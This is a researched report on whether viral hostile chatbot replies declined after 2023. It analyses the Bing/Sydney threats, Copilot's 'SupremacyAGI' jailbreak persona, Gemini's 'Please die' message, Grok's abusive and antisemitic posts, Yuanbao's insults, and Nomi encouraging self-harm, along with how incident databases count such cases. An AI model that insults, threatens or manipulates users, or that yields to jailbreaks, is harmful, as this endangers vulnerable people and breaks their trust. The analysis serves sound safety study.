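# Did viral hostile chatbot replies become rarer after 2023?

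## What counts as a hostile reply, and why early 2023 is the starting point

Companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot to be polite, but the chatbots occasionally produce messages that threaten or insult users. Such messages became worldwide news in February 2023, after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and users posted screenshots of replies that berated them. The following months seemed quieter, perhaps because safety training had improved. New cases still surfaced from 2024 to 2026, and the number of people using chatbots has grown many times over. Did hostile replies become rarer after 2023, or did fewer of them become news?

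### What Bing's chatbot did

Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and admitted users from a waiting list. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, supplied the large language model that generated the chatbot's replies. A large language model is a program that predicts the next words from the text so far. Users soon extracted the chatbot's internal code name, Sydney, and people kept calling it that.

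A Reddit user asked a chatbot where the new Avatar film was showing, and it answered that the film had not come out yet because the year was 2022. When the user persisted, the chatbot suggested that the user's phone might have a virus and called the user "unreasonable and stubborn". It also wrote, "You have not been a good user," and it ended with an ultimatum that included a button for apologising. Simon Willison (2023) copied out the exchange in *Bing*, a post on his software blog. He could not prove that the screenshots were genuine, but he thought they matched other users' reports too closely to be fake.

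Willison also reproduced the reply to Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany who had got the chatbot to print its confidential instructions and had then tweeted about them. Von Hagen asked for its honest opinion of him, and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. The chatbot searched the web, found his posts, called him a potential threat and said that protecting its rules mattered more. It added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first," and warned that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

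An Associated Press reporter fared worse. According to the agency's story, which Arab News ran as *Is Bing too belligerent?* (2023), when asked about its past mistakes, the chatbot compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a murder in the 1990s, and said the reporter had an ugly face and bad teeth.

The best-known transcript belongs to Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at The New York Times. Other papers reprinted his account, including The Irish Times, which ran it as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why* (2023). During a two-hour conversation, Bing's chatbot said it loved him and argued that he should leave his wife. Roose conceded that he had pushed it out of its comfort zone, partly by asking about the dark desires of its "shadow self".

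An earlier complaint appeared on a Microsoft support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, when a user in India named Deepa Gupta described rude replies from a chatbot called Sydney. Mollman (2023), in the Fortune story *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reported that the chatbot turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia, and that it gave the reply quoted in the headline after a warning that Gupta might report it. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that it had begun testing a chat feature called Sydney in India in late 2020. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quoted another line from the thread, "I am perfect and superior", and added in 2025 that the forum had gone offline and only an archived copy remained.

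### Microsoft's fixes

In Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, the Bing team wrote that users could provoke replies outside the intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. It said this happened because long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and because the model tended to mirror the tone of the questions. Session length does not explain every case, since the Associated Press had received defensive replies after only a handful of questions.

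On 17 February Microsoft limited testers to 5 turns per conversation and 50 turns a day, with each turn consisting of one question and one reply. Microsoft told testers in the announcement, another post in its *The new Bing & Edge* series, that the vast majority of them found their answers within 5 turns. The chatbot now gave a stock refusal to questions about its feelings or about Sydney. Microsoft raised the limits to 6 and 60 within days (Microsoft, *The new Bing and Edge*), and by 1 June they were 30 and 300 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023).

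Such a cap lowers the number of hostile replies per conversation even if the model has not changed, because it cuts off the conversations most likely to go wrong. But 30 turns is twice the length at which the team had first found trouble, so by June the company was presumably relying on other measures as well. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's April description of its safeguards, gives some idea of what those were. Testers kept trying to make the system misbehave, and a second chatbot played the user in simulated conversations, which OpenAI's model GPT-4 scored for harmful content.

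### How an assistant learns its manners

A language model trained only to predict text from the web and books will continue a quarrel as readily as any other text, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Willison describes it, human trainers hold vast numbers of conversations with the model and select the best replies, and the model learns from those choices. If the trainers choose a calm reply over an insult, or a refusal over a recipe for poison, the model becomes more likely to reply that way. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, replaces some of the human judgments with the model's own, based on a written list of principles.

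After training a model, companies attach standing instructions to every conversation, which Microsoft calls a metaprompt. They also run classifiers, which sort text into categories and can withhold or remove a harmful reply. Roose and the Associated Press reporter both watched Bing messages vanish seconds after they appeared, which looks like a classifier acting late. The claim that safety training matured after 2023 means that developers did more of it and got better at it, so that a model stays civil even in conversations unlike those used in training. Instructions and classifiers can also make a product more polite, and a user who sees only the final reply cannot tell whether the training, the instructions or the classifiers made it so.

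### Hostile replies, viral cases and provocation

A hostile reply is a chatbot message that threatens, insults or demeans the user. By this definition, the most famous Bing transcript, Roose's, is a marginal case. The chatbot pestered him and belittled his marriage, and he slept badly afterwards, but it hardly threatened or insulted him. It also talked about stealing nuclear access codes, which was alarming but not aimed at him. The Associated Press transcript is a far clearer example, though it got less attention.

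A mainstream assistant is a general-purpose chatbot that a large company offers to the public. Companion and role-play apps such as Replika and Character.AI differ because their users often want a character with a temper.

A viral case is a hostile reply that spread on social media and that news outlets reported. One recorded case can cover many replies. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, grouped Bing's threats into a single entry, *Incident 503*, with seven reports attached. The reports include posts by two people the chatbot had threatened, von Hagen and the philosopher Seth Lazar.

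What came before the hostility also matters. The cinema conversation was unprovoked, since the user only asked an ordinary question and gave the correct year. Von Hagen's was mildly provoked, since he had tweeted about the chatbot's rules and then asked it to choose between those rules and his safety. Hostility is requested when the user asks for it, for example by asking for a merciless roast of their own haircut. A developer might reasonably treat the roast as good service and the cinema reply as a serious fault, so a figure that counts both together is hard to interpret. Some conversations are also hard to classify. Gupta's complaint falls somewhere between unprovoked and provoked, and a cropped screenshot may leave out the provocation.

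### The claim that chatbots became tame

In *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* (2024), Roose called the year after his conversation with Sydney "surprisingly tame". He wrote that Microsoft had given Bing "a lobotomy" and that other companies had stripped their chatbots of anything like a strong personality. He had tested dozens of chatbots for any trace of Sydney's edge, and "nothing has come close". The complaint he now heard most often was that chatbots were boring.

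He attributed the change to the big developers, which had used RLHF and constitutional AI to make their products as predictable as possible. Their corporate clients would not tolerate outbursts, he said, and the developers feared regulators, lawsuits and bad press. He acknowledged that smaller companies sold chatbots with more personality, and that determined users could still trick the big developers' chatbots into misbehaving.

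Roose is a good witness to how chatbots usually behaved in early 2024. He had tested dozens of them and would have noticed if mainstream assistants were still as hostile as Bing had been. But he could have missed rare hostile replies. A tester who sees none in 1,000 conversations can be about 95% confident only that the rate is below 3 in 1,000, and at that rate a million conversations would still produce 3,000 hostile replies. His column is also mostly about personality, and a bland assistant could still be hostile on rare occasions.

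### From viral cases to a rate

What the public sees is the number of viral cases. On average, that number is a product of three things:

viral cases = amount of use × rate of hostile replies × chance that one is shared and reported

If use is measured in conversations, the rate is the number of hostile replies per conversation. To compare two periods, divide one by the other:

change in rate = change in viral cases ÷ (change in use × change in the chance of a report)

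Suppose viral cases fall from ten a year to five while chatbot use grows tenfold. If a hostile reply is as likely to make the news as before, the rate of hostile replies per use has fallen to a twentieth of what it was. But if reporters have tired of the subject and a hostile reply is only a hundredth as likely to make the news, the rate has risen fivefold. Telling which happened requires figures for both use and reporting.

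Three questions therefore need separate answers: whether there are fewer viral cases, whether hostile replies are rarer per conversation, and whether the press reports them less. Roose's column relates mostly to the second question, and only loosely.

The chance that a hostile reply gets reported can change greatly within a few months, as it did with Sydney. Gupta's complaint sat on the forum for about three months, and outsiders noticed it only after they had learned from the February stories what to look for. Semafor found that the customer service representative who answered it did not seem to know what it was about, and that Mikhail Parakhin, a senior Microsoft executive, had tweeted that Sydney ran in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. A New Yorker investigation, summarised in Madhyamam's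 *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022. Microsoft confirmed this after first denying it. If Gupta's Sydney ran on that model, much the same system produced much the same insults in November and February, but only the February ones made the front page. The chance of a report also depends on whom the chatbot insults, and a story is almost certain if it compares an Associated Press reporter to Hitler.

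Microsoft's own estimate had the same problem. In WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft corporate vice president, told NPR that the bad conversations were "literally a handful of examples" among what were by then a million testers. This doesn't give the rate of hostile conversations, because Mehdi could count only the examples that had come to light, and each tester may have held many conversations. Microsoft had also said that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If each tester had held just one conversation, about 10,000 would have been that long, which is past the point at which the Bing team itself expected the tone to slip. It is unknown how many of those turned hostile.

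### A baseline at a famous peak

People measure the decline from February 2023 because so many hostile replies surfaced that month, which biases the comparison toward showing a decline. When someone picks out a quantity for being extreme, and it varies partly by luck, it will usually be less extreme the next time they measure it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Implementation Science Workshop*, a commentary on a programme for heavy users of health care, gives the example of an athlete whose great start to the season earns a magazine cover, and whose next few games disappoint. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that without a comparison group, observers easily mistake this return toward the average for the effect of a programme.

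Viral cases are few enough that chance can considerably affect the yearly count. If the true average were five a year, counts of two or eight would both be unremarkable. In February 2023, reporters and enthusiasts also had a new kind of product and were keen to find its limits, a combination unlikely to recur. Some decline in viral cases was therefore likely even if no developer had changed its training.

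Luck is only part of the explanation, because Bing was also an outlier among the assistants of the time. The Associated Press story in Arab News described ChatGPT as far less likely to churn out insults, and quoted the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who found it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed guardrails OpenAI already had. Willison guessed that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and relied on written instructions instead. If either man was even roughly right, much of the fall after February came from Microsoft fixing Bing with methods OpenAI was already using, so it is weak evidence about whether safety training in general improved in the years after.

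The choice of starting month can reverse the trend. ChatGPT opened to the public at the end of November 2022, and Willison noted in mid-February that it had produced nothing like the range of strange screenshots that Bing had in a few days. Someone who started counting in December 2022 would begin with those quieter months and find that viral cases went up.

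## The viral cases from 2024 to 2026

In *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (2024), Davalos and Bass reported that Microsoft's Copilot told a user "I don't care if you live or die" in February 2024, a year after Bing's outbursts. The user had said they had PTSD and asked it to avoid emojis. Microsoft blamed prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems". Inquirer's *Microsoft Copilot has alternate 'god-like' persona* reproduced one that Reddit and X users were trying, which addressed the chatbot as SupremacyAGI and got it to demand worship. Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked Copilot whether he should end it all, and it replied that maybe he had nothing to live for. Fraser denied using any trick to get that reply.

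### Gemini's message to a student, November 2024

Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was doing homework with Google's Gemini on 13 November 2024, according to Inquirer's *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student*. He asked about the challenges older adults face in making an income after retirement, and later asked Gemini to verify a fact. Gemini replied with a paragraph that CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* printed in full. It began, "This is for you, human. You and only you," called him a burden on society and a stain on the universe, and ended, "Please die. Please." Google did not blame Reddy for the reply.

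His sister Sumedha, who was sitting next to him, posted the exchange on Reddit, and it went viral from there, as TechRadar's *Did Google's Gemini AI spontaneously threaten a user?* recounted. She told CBS News that someone alone and considering self-harm might not have survived reading such a message.

Google told CBS News that large language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses", that this response had violated its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar outputs. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* quoted a statement on X in which the company called it an apparently "isolated incident specific to this conversation". Google gave no cause in either statement. "Non-sensical" is a poor description of a grammatical message that stuck to one theme and addressed its reader directly. Gemini may even have based the insults on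 the subject of the homework, since people do call the old a burden on society.

In the Google developer forum thread *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die."*, one user argued that the student was cheating on an online test and had accidentally pasted in stray text from the test's web page just before the reply. This is speculation, though unusual input could make a strange reply more likely. Even if the theory is right, the student had neither insulted nor baited the chatbot, so the reply was unprovoked.

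### Grok's two episodes in 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on Musk's social network X, so other users can see a hostile reply as soon as it is posted. In March 2025 an Indian user asked it to list his "10 best mutuals", meaning accounts that follow each other. When Grok didn't answer, the user wrote something harsh, and Grok replied in Hindi with slang and abuse, according to The Week's *IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang abuses* (2025). *Grok AI's Abusive Response on Social Media* (2025), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, includes a headline quoting Grok's explanation, which translates roughly as "I was only having a bit of fun".

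Other users joined in, calling Grok a coward when it was slow to answer a question about Indian politicians, and it gave them hostile replies too, the German broadcaster DW reported. Users had provoked these replies. India's IT ministry contacted X to find out why they had happened, and The Wire's *Govt in touch with Elon Musk's X* relayed a report that officials were trying to work out whether the user who wrote the prompt, the company that made the model, or the platform that carried it was responsible.

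The July episode was much more notorious. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that on 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without any prompting in that direction. Musk's first explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Days later xAI blamed its own update, saying that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July it had mistakenly restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

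Willison (2025) quotes the part of xAI's statement that identified the harmful instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect a post's tone, context and language in its response, and to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI said that together these instructions led Grok to put engaging the user above its core values and to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread. Microsoft had described a milder version of this in 2023, when it found that Bing's model tended to mirror the tone of the questions.

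Most of Grok's posts that day don't meet the definition of a hostile reply because they targeted third parties. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* mentions Polish politicians and Turkey's President Erdogan, and Turkey responded by blocking some of Grok's content. The episode is still relevant because it is probably the best-remembered chatbot scandal of 2025, and xAI explained it in more detail than any other company explained its own scandal.

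A month later, screenshots of Gemini being hostile toward itself went viral. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini AI faces backlash over meltdown and disturbing user messages* reports that while trying to fix a bug, Gemini said it was quitting, declared the code cursed and called itself "a disgrace" more than 60 times.

### Yuanbao's insults in early 2026

The Chinese social media and gaming company Tencent offers an assistant called Yuanbao inside its app WeChat. A user called Jianghan asked it to fix a bug that stopped an emoji feature from responding to double-clicks. Yuanbao called the request "stupid", told the user to "get lost" and suggested using a plugin instead, according to Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026). Li (2026), in *Tencent apologizes for rude AI*, translated another line as "Why are you so annoying?" Jianghan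 may not have been the only target, since several people shared screenshots and screen recordings of such replies, according to TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026).

Business Insider, writing on a Tuesday, dated Jianghan's post to the previous Friday, 2 January 2026. OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026) gives 4 January, presumably because news coverage began around then.

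Tencent confirmed the episode, so Jianghan's later deletion of the post is little reason to doubt it. Yuanbao's official account replied under the post, apologised, and called the insults a likely "rare model output anomaly". It said a review of the system logs had found no human intervention and nothing in the user's actions that triggered the insults. Tencent had an incentive to mention any provocation it found, so its statement is good evidence that the replies were unprovoked.

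It happened again on Chinese New Year's Eve, 16 February, when a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive picture. He requested several changes, and the final version had an obscene insult about the reader's mother in place of the blessing. Tencent apologised and blamed abnormal outputs in "multi-turn interactions", according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026). OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation* (2026) adds that the company acknowledged similar problems in the past. Since the man had asked for a greeting, it is a little unclear whether the insult applied to him or to the card's recipient, but he had done nothing to invite it.

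TechNode took both stories from IThome, a Chinese-language site. English-speaking readers heard of them because a few outlets translated them, and similar episodes in other languages could easily have gone unreported in English.

### The rest of 2026

No mainstream assistant appears to have gone viral for insulting or threatening its user between March and November 2026. A clip of an AI job interviewer responding angrily spread in October, but that was a different kind of product. In early December, a chatbot named Emma went viral for making strange noises when a user asked it to repeat the letter A 100 times. *AI Chatbot 'Emma' Breaks Into Eerie Laughter* (Ameesha S, 2026) described the noises as eerie, but nobody reported an insult.

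The table lists the episodes that involved mainstream assistants.

| Date | Assistant | What came before | Company's explanation | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Copilot | A plea to avoid emojis; a question about suicide | Prompts written to defeat the safety systems | Disputed |
| Nov 2024 | Gemini | Homework questions about ageing | "Non-sensical" output, isolated | Unprovoked |
| Mar 2025 | Grok | A harsh comment after Grok failed to answer | India's IT ministry asked X for one | Provoked |
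| Jul 2025 | Grok | Varied; sometimes nothing relevant | Old instructions restored by mistake | Mixed; mostly aimed at third parties |
| Aug 2025 | Gemini | A bug to fix | Not established | Unprovoked; aimed at itself |
| Jan 2026 | Yuanbao | Requests to correct code | Rare anomaly in the model's output | Unprovoked |
| Feb 2026 | Yuanbao | Repeated changes to a greeting picture | Abnormal output over several turns | Unprovoked |

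### Borderline cases and the rule for counting

News stories about "rogue" chatbots group these episodes with others that are only loosely similar. Four of those others show how much the list depends on the inclusion rule.

In January 2024, a customer of the delivery company DPD who could not get help finding a parcel asked its chatbot to write a haiku criticising the company and then to swear. The chatbot did both, criticising DPD rather than the customer. The exchange went viral and DPD switched the chatbot off, according to The Robin Report's *Woolworths' Chatbot Went Rogue*.

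The same article is mainly about Olive, the phone and chat assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths. In February 2026 customers complained that Olive asked for their date of birth and then rambled about its mother, supposedly born in the same year. Olive told one caller's family about its mother's angry voice. Woolworths removed the birthday lines, which it said an employee had written several years earlier. People found Olive unsettling, but it had not been hostile to anyone.

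Nomi is a companion app whose developer, Glimpse AI, promises "unfiltered chats". An academic who studies such apps tested it and described the results in The Conversation's *An AI companion chatbot is inciting self-harm, sexual violence and terror attacks* (2025). When the researcher feigned suicidal thoughts, the character encouraged suicide, and it later supported violence against others. Glimpse AI called the test "a bad-faith jailbreak attempt", meaning an attempt to trick the model into ignoring its limits, and complained that it had not received the evidence. The Conversation had sent it a detailed summary but withheld the full transcript. In September 2025, an Australian posing as a 15-year-old recorded a Nomi character urging him to kill his father, according to AI Incident Database's *Nomi AI Companion Allegedly Directs Australian User to Stab Father*. Both episodes are more dangerous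 than anything Yuanbao wrote. But Nomi isn't a mainstream assistant, both users were testing it, and it went along with them enthusiastically rather than becoming hostile to them.

The job interviewer is harder to classify. A TikTok user called The Dreadful Studio answered an AI avatar's questions about a management position in invented words. The avatar told him, "This is an absolute waste of my time," and suggested he might be having a breakdown or be unable to speak English, according to Futurism's *Footage of AI Job Interviewer Going Berserk Is Genuinely Terrifying* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Man Ragebaits AI Interviewer With Gibberish Answers and Almost Made It 'Cry'* (2026) makes clear that he did it deliberately. The avatar plainly insulted him, so the reply was hostile, though provoked. However, it came from recruitment software, and he is an influencer who filmed it for an audience, so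 the clip may have been staged.

Counting each episode once, including these borderline ones, gives the following totals. Each row keeps the cases from the row above and adds more.

| Rule | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to November | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream assistant, unprovoked, aimed at the user | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Adding provoked replies | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Adding hostility toward third parties or the chatbot itself | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
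| Adding other kinds of chatbot, and requested or test cases | 3 | 5 | 3 | 11 |

Copilot is in the second row because Microsoft said users had baited it. Anyone who believes Fraser instead would move it to the first row. Olive is not in the table. Counting it as a chatbot that upset people would raise the last total to 12.

2025 was the best of the three years by the table's first row and the worst by its last, but neither result is much of a trend. If unprovoked cases arrived independently at an average of one a year, about 37% of years would have none by chance alone, and about 26% would have two or more. The two Yuanbao cases also occurred within seven weeks of each other, and arguably should count as one if they had a common fault.

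The comparison with 2023 has the same weakness. If each product's bad spell counts as one episode, Bing's outbursts are a single episode, and the strictest row shows hardly any fall. If each transcript counts separately, the transcripts from a couple of weeks of Bing would outnumber everything in that row. People who say that viral hostility declined are probably counting transcripts, and those who say that it never stopped are probably counting episodes.

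The definition leaves out some grave harms, whichever row one uses. In March 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that Gemini had convinced his 36-year-old son that the two were in love, then led him toward a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport and toward suicide (Angelo, 2026, *Google's AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love*). No court had yet tested these allegations. The father alleged nothing resembling an insult, so a count of hostile replies could fall to zero while harm of this kind grew.

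### What set the chatbots off

Only xAI reported testing for a cause. Its engineers ran "ablations", removing parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered, and narrowed the problem to a few lines of instructions. The timing supports their finding, since the trouble began within hours of the update. The evidence on the other episodes consists of company statements, without published tests, and transcripts from which outsiders can guess the cause.

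Goading by users explains the March 2025 Grok replies, the job interviewer case and, by Microsoft's account, the Copilot replies. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding that a third of US chatbot users had sworn at or insulted their chatbot, yet very few stories about chatbots insulting users back made the news in these three years. Either mainstream assistants usually stay calm under abuse, or people who start the quarrel don't post it, and the news stories don't provide enough evidence to tell which.

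In Creative Good's *AI bots have begun showing their contempt for humans*, Mark Hurst contrasted the interviewer with an earlier interview bot that had politely repeated a candidate's nonsense back. He argued that technology companies now program their machines to show contempt. One clip is weak evidence for that. The vendor may have told the avatar to insist on relevant answers, and the model may have produced the angry tone without being told to.

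The oldest explanation is long conversations. Microsoft said in 2023 that Bing went wrong in them, and Tencent's second explanation is similar. The kind of conversation may matter as much as its length. Both Yuanbao users were asking for corrections, and Gemini began calling itself a disgrace while failing to fix a bug. People on coding forums often get irritated when they keep returning to the same mistake. A model that learned from such threads might imitate that irritation, directing it at the user in Yuanbao's case and at itself in Gemini's. This is a guess, but it would explain why a request about emojis ended in the reply "get lost".

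The remaining kind of case is a single hostile reply with no visible trigger, and Gemini's message to Reddy is the best example. A language model usually chooses each next word partly at random from the likely candidates. Safety training makes an insult much less likely but not impossible, so across enough conversations, a few replies will turn insulting for no reason that anyone can find in the transcript. Once a reply contains one contemptuous sentence, the model is more likely to continue in the same tone. The chant-like repetition in Gemini's message fits this account. Tencent's description of its January case as a low-probability error fits too, although a company could describe almost any fault that way.

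### Which of these safety training could have prevented

Safety training is meant to prevent replies like those from Gemini and Yuanbao, which insulted users who had made ordinary requests. Google and Tencent very likely did such training, and it probably made these replies uncommon without eliminating them. More training might have prevented these particular ones, though nobody can show that for a single reply.

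An output classifier seems like a more reliable fix for Gemini. According to CBS News, Google says Gemini has filters against disrespectful and dangerous content, yet a message telling the user to die got through, though such a message should be among the easiest to catch. The insult in the New Year card is harder to catch because it was inside a picture, and a text-only filter could miss it.

Training can also teach a chatbot to stay polite when a user swears at it, if the developer wants that. Grok's appeal rests partly on giving less filtered answers than its rivals, and some of the Indian users who goaded it were evidently enjoying themselves. xAI might have seen the banter in March as the product working as intended, but it could hardly say the same of Grok's replies in July.

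Grok's July posts came from a change to its instructions, and xAI has not suggested that it retrained the model that night. A more thoroughly trained model might have kept to its values despite the old lines in those instructions, and xAI has acknowledged that Grok did not. An easier precaution would have been to test the instructions on a few hundred posts before releasing them. The episode complicates the claim that training has brought steady improvement, because a company can undo much of that improvement in one evening, and a test of Grok in June would not have revealed the problem.

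A person wrote Olive's lines about birthdays, so that part of the case had nothing to do with training. DPD could have made its bot refuse to swear, but whether a bot is at fault for swearing on request is mostly a question about the company's image.

### How often it happens

These episodes show that mainstream assistants were still insulting users who had not provoked them in late 2024 and early 2026, well after developers had learned how to prevent most such replies. They also suggest that the behaviour has changed form. Bing's chatbot kept up an aggrieved personality over many messages and threatened to act on its grievances. The later unprovoked replies were short bursts of abuse, and none threatened to do anything to the user.

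Google called its case isolated and Tencent called its own rare, but neither said how many hostile replies it had found or how many conversations it had checked. Sumedha Reddy had heard from people who claimed to understand the technology that "this kind of thing happens all the time", although she had never come across anything so malicious herself. These statements could all be true, since even very rare replies add up over enough conversations.

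Most hostile replies would never reach a newspaper. On 12 April 2026 a user reported that Gemini had responded to a series of typed dots by calling them "childish", "pathetic" and "garbage", and by swearing at the user. The account survives in Workalizer's *When AI Goes Rogue*, a post on a software vendor's blog, and may be untrue or exaggerated. If it is accurate, Gemini again abused a user with almost no provocation, 17 months after its message to Reddy. No news outlet appears to have reported it.

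## Incident databases and the press coverage behind them

Eleven viral episodes are too few to establish a trend. Incident databases hold far more cases, collected year after year. The main ones are the AI Incident Database, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. All three depend mainly on news reports, so they usually don't include hostile replies that no reporter covered.

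### How the databases collect and sort cases

Anyone can submit an article to the AI Incident Database through a web form. Editors decide whether it describes a harm, then either open a new incident or attach the article to an existing one. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The editors don't define harm strictly. Contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred, as *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) explains. A chatbot's insult can therefore be included if someone submits an article about it and an editor agrees that being insulted is a harm.

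A research assistant assembled much of the AI Incident Database's original collection by searching Google and reading the promising results on the first three pages. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, readers should treat the entries as "public incidents", meaning those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act and a Californian statute, now require developers to report incidents to the authorities. But only the most serious cases meet the threshold, according to Booth (2026) in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, so a rude reply would fall well short of it.

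The OECD's monitor is automated. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the remaining steps. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. An incident has caused harm, for example to someone's health, rights or property, while a hazard could plausibly lead to such harm. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes their most common label. Finally, another model compares the event's summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and checks whether the events belong together.

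MIT's tracker uses language models to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and classify each incident by cause, type of risk, severity and other features, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. This makes the database easier to search for patterns, but the tracker collects no reports of its own, so a case that the database's editors never received is missing from MIT's charts too.

### The totals

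The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index. The yearly figure had stayed under 100 until 2022. The database's editors keep adding older cases, so these totals change after publication.

The OECD counted 92 reported incidents a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025. Stanford HAI gives a peak of 435 in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026.

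The AI Incident Database has also grown faster in 2026. Its editors added 101 entries between August and October 2025, going by the numbering in *AI Incident Roundup*, a regular review by one of the editors (Atherton, 2025). A later roundup reported 108 more in the following three months (Atherton, 2026). By mid-November 2026, the numbering on the database's front page had reached 1828, which implies about 210 new entries since the end of July, or 60 a month.

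None of this shows that chatbots became more hostile, because very little of it concerns chatbots insulting people. Of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence, and only 11 under chatbots and the risks of talking to them. The OECD covers an even wider range of subjects. Its entries for 9 and 10 November 2026 include job cuts at the airline Qantas, Norway's limits on new data centres, and a German official's forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years. Governments have good reason to monitor all of these, but a surge in any of them would raise the total even if no chatbot were hostile.

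The OECD also tracks incidents as a share of all AI events in the news. OECD (2026), a talk at an AI conference in January, reported that this share was stable while the number of incidents rose. According to the monitor's front page in November, the share had fallen. Either way, much of the growth in incidents reflects growth in AI news generally. The share still doesn't account for how much people use AI, and it would fall if newspapers published twice as many stories about AI investment, even if chatbots behaved no better.

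A survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey provides a rough check that doesn't depend on the press. It found that 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024 and the same share did in 2025, but the proportion of those organisations with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. So press coverage doesn't explain all of the growth in incidents, although the survey covered incidents of all kinds and hardly any of them can have been hostile replies.

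### Searching for hostile replies

A more useful count would include only entries about hostile replies from mainstream assistants. It would exclude hostility toward third parties and dangerous advice given in a friendly tone.

The database's entries on Bing from February 2023 can be compared with the 257 entries its editors added between February and July 2026. Atherton (2026) listed 109 of the later entries in the May edition of *AI Incident Roundup* and 148 in the August edition. Judging by their titles, only one of the 257 meets the rule, Incident 1382, in which Tencent's Yuanbao insulted a user who wanted help with code.

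Bing accounts for at least four entries in February 2023. The clearest is Incident 503, about its threats against users. *Seth Lazar*, the AI Incident Database's page on one of the people Bing threatened, dates the incident to 14 February. Another, Incident 511, is the quarrel over cinema times. Its summary in the database mentions only an "erratic conversation", so a keyword search for threats or insults would miss it. The database's *Incident 477* is mainly about invented facts and imitated emotions, but one of the attached articles describes Bing as berating users. The fourth, listed in the database's *Bing users*, concerns factual errors, so it doesn't count as hostile.

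| Date of incident | Entry | What happened | Meets the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Feb 2023 | 468 | Bing made factual errors on controversial topics | No |
| Feb 2023 | 477 | Bing imitated emotions and berated some users | Partly |
| 12 Feb 2023 | 511 | Bing quarrelled with a user about cinema times | Yes, judging by the transcript |
| 14 Feb 2023 | 503 | Bing threatened users | Yes |
| 2 Jan 2026 | 1382 | Yuanbao insulted a user | Yes |
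| 11 Feb 2026 | 1373 | A coding agent published an accusatory post about a software maintainer | No, he was not its user |
| 12 Feb 2026 | 1393 | Woolworths' Olive talked about its angry mother | No |
| 10 Mar 2026 | 1437 | Grok wrote sexist abuse about Switzerland's finance minister | No, a user prompted it and she was a third party |

This gives two or three entries for 2023 and one for 2026. The yearly series is incomplete because most entries from 2024 and 2025, such as Gemini's message to Reddy, fall outside both stretches. Cases from 2026 may also have entered the database after July.

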